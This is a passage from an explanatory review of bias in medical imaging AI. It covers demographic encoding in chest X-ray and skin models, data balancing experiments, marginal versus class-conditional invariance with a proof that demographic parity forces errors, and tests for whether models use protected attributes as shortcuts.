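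Other kinds of scan may reveal less about race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) examined ultrasound videos of the heart. The researchers' networks predicted age and sex accurately across institutions, but they predicted race much less accurately and did so poorly at a new institution. The researchers concluded that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations.

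### Whether encoding explains unequal diagnosis

The result caused alarm because researchers already knew that chest X-ray models wrongly labelled Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male patients. Gichoya and colleagues linked the two findings, writing that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes by race. But they measured no new disparities and did not test whether disease models use race.

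Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that encoding protected attributes leads to unequal performance. They trained new classifiers that could recover age, race and sex from their disease models' representations, across several diseases and for chest X-rays, eye images and skin images.

That test cannot settle the question alone, as Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, the published version of their 2021 paper. As noted in the first section, race could be predicted about as well from a network trained only on ordinary photographs as from a disease model. The same was true of a disease model trained only on White patients, which could not have learned an association between race and disease. For sex, the AUROC was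 above 0.90 with the photograph network, the main disease model and a disease model trained only on men.

They then examined the diagnostic gaps in two public collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Without changing the training data, they resampled the test data so that the racial groups matched in size, age and disease rates. A false positive for "no finding" is a patient with a recorded finding whom the model labels as healthy.

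| | CheXpert: original | CheXpert: resampled | MIMIC-CXR: original | MIMIC-CXR: resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding", false positives: White (%) | 20 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| "No finding", false positives: Asian (%) | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| "No finding", false positives: Black (%) | 23 | 20 | 25 | 21 |
| Fluid around the lungs, detected: White (%) | 77 | 78 | 84 | 85 |
| Fluid around the lungs, detected: Asian (%) | 78 | 80 | 84 | 82 |
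| Fluid around the lungs, detected: Black (%) | 71 | 72 | 79 | 80 |

For "no finding", the racial gap disappeared on CheXpert and nearly disappeared on MIMIC-CXR. Age is a likely reason, because Black patients in CheXpert were five to eight years younger on average than the others, and the model tended to group younger patients with healthy ones. Training on one collection and testing on the other left the gaps much the same, which also suggests that they came from the mix of patients in the test data. The original gap is still harmful, because a hospital has to diagnose the patients it has, and it would send more of its sick Black patients home.

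The gap remained for fluid around the lungs. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the model's use of race caused it, but they could not rule out a weak association. They note that if doctors had systematically misdiagnosed one group, the labels would be wrong, and resampling could not correct them.

There is also evidence that cues to race contribute to unequal diagnosis. Parikh and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Lotter reports that the settings used to take chest X-rays influence how networks recognise race, and that reducing the influence of these settings lessens underdiagnosis bias.

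### What balancing does to diagnostic gaps

The case for balancing medical data goes back at least to 2020, when *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues) linked under-representation in training data to worse performance on chest X-rays. Later results were less uniform. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial skin cancer network trained on more than 150,000 images, mostly of men. A 2022 test by Sies and colleagues found no significant difference in the network's performance between the sexes.

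Raumanns and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on the same task. From a public archive of close-up skin images, they drew seven training sets in which women made up 0%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% or 100% of the patients. They used an optimisation method to select the images so that each set met its ratios exactly. The sets were the same size, with about 3,500 images for training and 880 for validation. In each set, half the lesions were malignant and half the patients of each sex were under 60.

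The proportion of women was also the same among malignant and benign lesions in each set, so sex did not help predict the diagnosis. The experiment therefore separates the effect of unequal shares from the effect of a misleading correlation. For each mix, the researchers trained an ordinary ResNet-50, a version that also learned to predict the patient's sex, and an adversarial version, with five random seeds each. They tested all 105 runs on balanced sets of 1,264 images. Overall AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.85 for all three methods.

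The ordinary network did better on men when men made up 75% or more of the training data. It did about equally well on both sexes when women made up 50%, 75% or 95%, and better on women when the data included only women. The balanced mix therefore closed the gap, but so did two heavily female ones. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that networks fit male-specific cues more readily, though they did not test this.

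The other two methods did not reliably close the gap when most patients were men, and in the balanced set the ordinary network had no noticeable gap to close. However, results from the version that predicted sex suggest that encoding a patient's sex more accurately need not make diagnosis less equal. Its AUROC for sex was 0.732 with balanced data, compared with 0.644 when 95% of patients were men, yet it diagnosed the sexes more equally with balanced data.

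Balancing the training data by age did not equalize diagnostic accuracy. The researchers defined five age brackets, from 50 and under to 81 and over, and trained on three mixes. The first had 35% of its patients in the youngest bracket and 5% in the oldest, the second had 20% in each bracket, and the third reversed the proportions of the first. The youngest patients got the most accurate diagnoses with all three mixes. With the balanced mix, AUROC was generally below 0.85 for patients over 60, although it was higher for those aged 71 to 80 than with the mix weighted toward younger patients.

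Older skin has more wrinkles and pigment changes, which may hide signs of disease. The age brackets were also less balanced than they look. In the youngest bracket, patients with malignant lesions were mostly close to 50, while those with benign lesions spanned its whole age range. A network could use apparent age as a clue to the diagnosis, which would make this bracket easier to classify. The mix with mostly older patients had only 2,348 training images, about half as many as the mix with mostly younger ones, so it did not fully test whether more data from older people would help.

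Raumanns and colleagues did no significance tests, and the patterns changed when they tested the networks on images from other collections. But Klingenberg and colleagues (2023), whom they cite, also found a gap with balanced training data. Their network for detecting Alzheimer's disease, trained on brain scans from equal numbers of women and men, did markedly better on women.

### Two kinds of independence

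When balancing the data doesn't close the gaps, developers may want to remove the protected attribute from the representation instead. Parikh and colleagues argue that the consequences of doing so depend on what the representation is required to be independent of.

Let Z be the representation, A the patient's group and Y the true diagnosis. Marginal invariance requires representations to have the same distribution in every group:

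p(z | a) = p(z)

The model computes its prediction from z alone, so its predictions also have the same distribution in every group. This is demographic parity, and it holds at every decision threshold, which is more than the criterion requires.

Class-conditional invariance makes the comparison only among patients with the same diagnosis:

p(z | y, a) = p(z | y)

Sick women and sick men then get the same distribution of scores, as do healthy women and healthy men. The true-positive and false-positive rates are therefore the same for women and men, a condition called equalized odds.

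The two requirements conflict when a disease is more common in one group. The distribution of representations in a group is a mixture:

p(z | a) = πₐ p(z | sick, a) + (1 − πₐ) p(z | healthy, a)

where πₐ is the disease's prevalence in group a. If sick patients look alike in both groups, and so do healthy ones, the mixtures still differ because one contains more sick patients. Making them identical requires changing how the model represents sick or healthy people in at least one group.

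Even a perfect diagnosis reveals something about group membership when disease rates differ between groups. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 30% of the first and 10% of the second have a disease. Someone who sees only the correct diagnoses and guesses that every sick patient is in the first group and every healthy patient is in the second will be right 60% of the time. Lowering that figure to 50%, the accuracy of random guessing, would require misdiagnosing some patients.

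### Why demographic parity forces errors

As the first section noted, under demographic parity the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in prevalence between them. Parikh and colleagues cite earlier proofs, and a short calculation shows why this is true.

Let r be the share of patients whom the model labels as sick, which is the same in both groups. In group a, let mₐ be the share of patients who are sick but whom the model misses, and fₐ the share who are healthy but whom it labels as sick. The group's error rate is eₐ = mₐ + fₐ. The patients labelled as sick are the truly sick ones, minus the missed cases, plus the false alarms:

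r = πₐ − mₐ + fₐ

Rearranging gives

|πₐ − r| = |mₐ − fₐ| ≤ mₐ + fₐ = eₐ

so a group's error rate is at least the distance between its prevalence and r. Adding up the two groups gives

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − r| + |π₁ − r| ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

The last step holds because the distance between the two prevalences can't be greater than the sum of their distances from r.

With prevalences of 30% and 10%, the error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points. The table shows the best possible results with 100 patients in each group:

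| Patients labelled as sick in each group | Errors in the group with 30 sick | Errors in the group with 10 sick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 missed | 0 |
| 20 | 10 missed | 10 false alarms |
| 30 | 0 | 20 false alarms |

The calculation does not show which group the errors affect. In the middle row, the errors are split evenly between the groups, but the model finds only 67% of the sick patients in one group and all of them in the other. The model satisfies demographic parity but not equalized odds.

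If prediction rates are only approximately equal, the minimum falls by the remaining difference. A model whose rates differ by five points could have error rates that add up to as little as 15 points. None of the 2,040 evaluations that Parikh and colleagues ran on tabular data fell below this minimum.

Joint balancing removes this minimum in the training data but not in the clinic, where the disease is still more common in one group.

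### Results on chest X-rays

Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of invariance on two findings in CheXpert, edema (fluid in the lungs) and an enlarged heart. To widen the difference in prevalence, they removed half the images of women with the finding from both the training and the test data. In the test data for edema, 20.5% of the women's images and 30.9% of the men's then showed it. They used fair normalizing flows, a method that transforms the representations so that the two groups' distributions match. These are the results with the strongest setting, averaged over three runs:

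| | AUROC for the finding | AUROC for recovering sex | Gap in prediction rates | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema: ordinary training | 0.839 | 0.978 | 0.147 | 0.102 |
| Edema: marginal | 0.830 | 0.623 | 0.009 | 0.048 |
| Edema: class-conditional | 0.834 | 0.596 | 0.054 | 0.016 |
| Enlarged heart: ordinary training | 0.848 | 0.978 | 0.130 | 0.092 |
| Enlarged heart: marginal | 0.840 | 0.644 | 0.005 | 0.051 |
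| Enlarged heart: class-conditional | 0.844 | 0.617 | 0.036 | 0.014 |

Each method came close to meeting the criterion it implies, with very little loss of accuracy. Class-conditional invariance is the better choice here because it gave smaller gaps in error rates and slightly better recognition of the findings.

But these results are less damaging to marginal invariance than the paper's general argument suggests, because marginal invariance also halved the gap in error rates. The ordinary model relied on sex more than the difference in prevalence could justify. If its error rates had been equal for women and men, the gap in its prediction rates for edema would have been the difference in prevalence (10.4 points) times the difference between its true-positive and false-positive rates, and so at most 10.4 points. The actual gap was 14.7 points, and removing information about sex corrected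 some of the excess.

The harm from marginal invariance is clearer when prevalence differs more between groups. In Dutch census data used to predict who had a high-level occupation, the researchers created a difference in prevalence of about 42 points between women and men. Marginal invariance increased the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31 and lowered AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71. With class-conditional invariance, the gap was 0.03 and AUROC was 0.89.

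Class-conditional invariance has costs of its own. It made the predicted risks less trustworthy, which matters if doctors read the number itself. On average, the model overestimated women's risk of edema by 5.0 points and underestimated men's by 2.3. With ordinary training, it was almost exactly right for women and 1.3 points too low for men. (Marginal invariance was worse, at 6.9 and 3.2 points.)

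Forcing a model's representations to have the same distribution across groups can hide real medical differences. Suppose women tend to get scanned later than men, so the sick women in a dataset are more seriously ill. Matching the distributions for sick women and sick men would then make the same representation stand for a more serious illness in a woman than in a man.

### Methods that fail to remove the information

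Parikh and colleagues chose normalizing flows after more popular methods had failed. They first tried a standard form of adversarial training and its class-conditional version, with eight adversary strengths and five random seeds. Other classifiers could still recover sex with an AUROC of about 0.95.

They then tried 51 configurations of various methods on edema, this time with the natural prevalences and a single run each. Some of the results are shown here:

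| | AUROC for edema | AUROC for recovering sex |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.840 | 0.961 |
| LEACE (linear removal) | 0.836–0.838 | 0.962–0.963 |
| LEACE after a nonlinear transformation | 0.818–0.836 | 0.831–0.905 |
| Normalizing flows | 0.771–0.838 | 0.561–0.854 |
| Penalty for differences between groups (MMD) | 0.802–0.819 | 0.514–0.650 |
| Obliviator | 0.749–0.759 | 0.500–0.514 |

The methods that hid sex almost completely also made the model worse at detecting edema. After the nonlinear version of LEACE was applied, linear classifiers recovered sex barely better than chance, but nonlinear ones still did well. A developer who ran only the linear test would have thought the removal had worked. Parikh and colleagues caution that these exploratory runs do not show that the methods fail in general.

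Fairness gaps can shrink even when a method fails to remove the protected attribute. With standard adversarial training on edema, the gap in error rates was only 0.033, although sex remained recoverable with an AUROC of 0.950. Parikh and colleagues suspect that many earlier methods also succeeded by limiting the model in a useful way without removing the attribute. New methods are still designed to remove such information. Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026), in *FairEnc*, train a glaucoma model to suppress cues to race, gender, ethnicity and language, and report smaller gaps between groups. The smaller gaps are a reason to use such a method, but not evidence that the information is gone.

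### Testing whether a model uses what it encodes

Encoding a protected attribute is still risky. If a classifier can recover the attribute, the model can also use it as a shortcut. Parikh and colleagues accept that this is a real danger when a model encodes the attribute more strongly than accurate prediction requires, as all their ordinarily trained models did. They recommend reducing the encoding to the lowest level that still allows accurate and fair predictions.

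*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test for shortcuts. The test requires a series of models that encode an attribute, such as age, to different degrees, and it measures the correlation between how strongly the models encode the attribute and how unfair they are. If models that encode age more strongly also have larger gaps between age groups, they are probably using age as a shortcut. If the gaps stay the same however strongly the models encode age, they more likely have another cause.

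The edema experiment happens to provide such a series, because Parikh and colleagues ran each kind of invariance at three strengths:

| | AUROC for sex, from the representation | AUROC for sex, from the score, same diagnosis | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.978 | 0.613 | 0.102 |
| Class-conditional, weak | 0.675 | 0.582 | 0.094 |
| Marginal, weak | 0.693 | 0.583 | 0.088 |
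| Marginal, strong | 0.623 | 0.555 | 0.048 |
| Class-conditional, medium | 0.613 | 0.537 | 0.042 |
| Marginal, medium | 0.631 | 0.519 | 0.019 |
| Class-conditional, strong | 0.596 | 0.513 | 0.016 |

Across these seven models, the correlation between how recoverable sex was from the representation and the gap in error rates is about 0.7. This suggests that the models used sex as a shortcut, as expected after the researchers removed half the women with edema from the training data. But the relationship is uneven. The weak settings removed most of the recoverable information but barely changed the gap, while small further reductions in that information closed most of the gap.

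The middle column tracks the gap much more closely, with a correlation of about 0.98. It measures how well a classifier can recover sex from the model's final score among patients with the same diagnosis. A strong correlation is partly to be expected, because a gap in error rates is itself a difference in scores between women and men with the same diagnosis. The measure is still a useful guide to where to look for harm, because information in the representation can harm a patient only if it changes the score. Most of the information that the weak settings removed apparently had little effect on the score.

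A difference in scores may arise because the model uses sex as a shortcut or because the disease is harder to see in one sex. Joint balancing can help distinguish these causes, because sex alone no longer helps predict the diagnosis in the training data. If a model trained on balanced data has a much smaller gap than one trained on an unbalanced set of the same size, the correlation between sex and diagnosis probably caused the larger gap. Any gap that remains must have another cause, such as mislabelled scans, unrecorded features, or real differences in how the disease appears.
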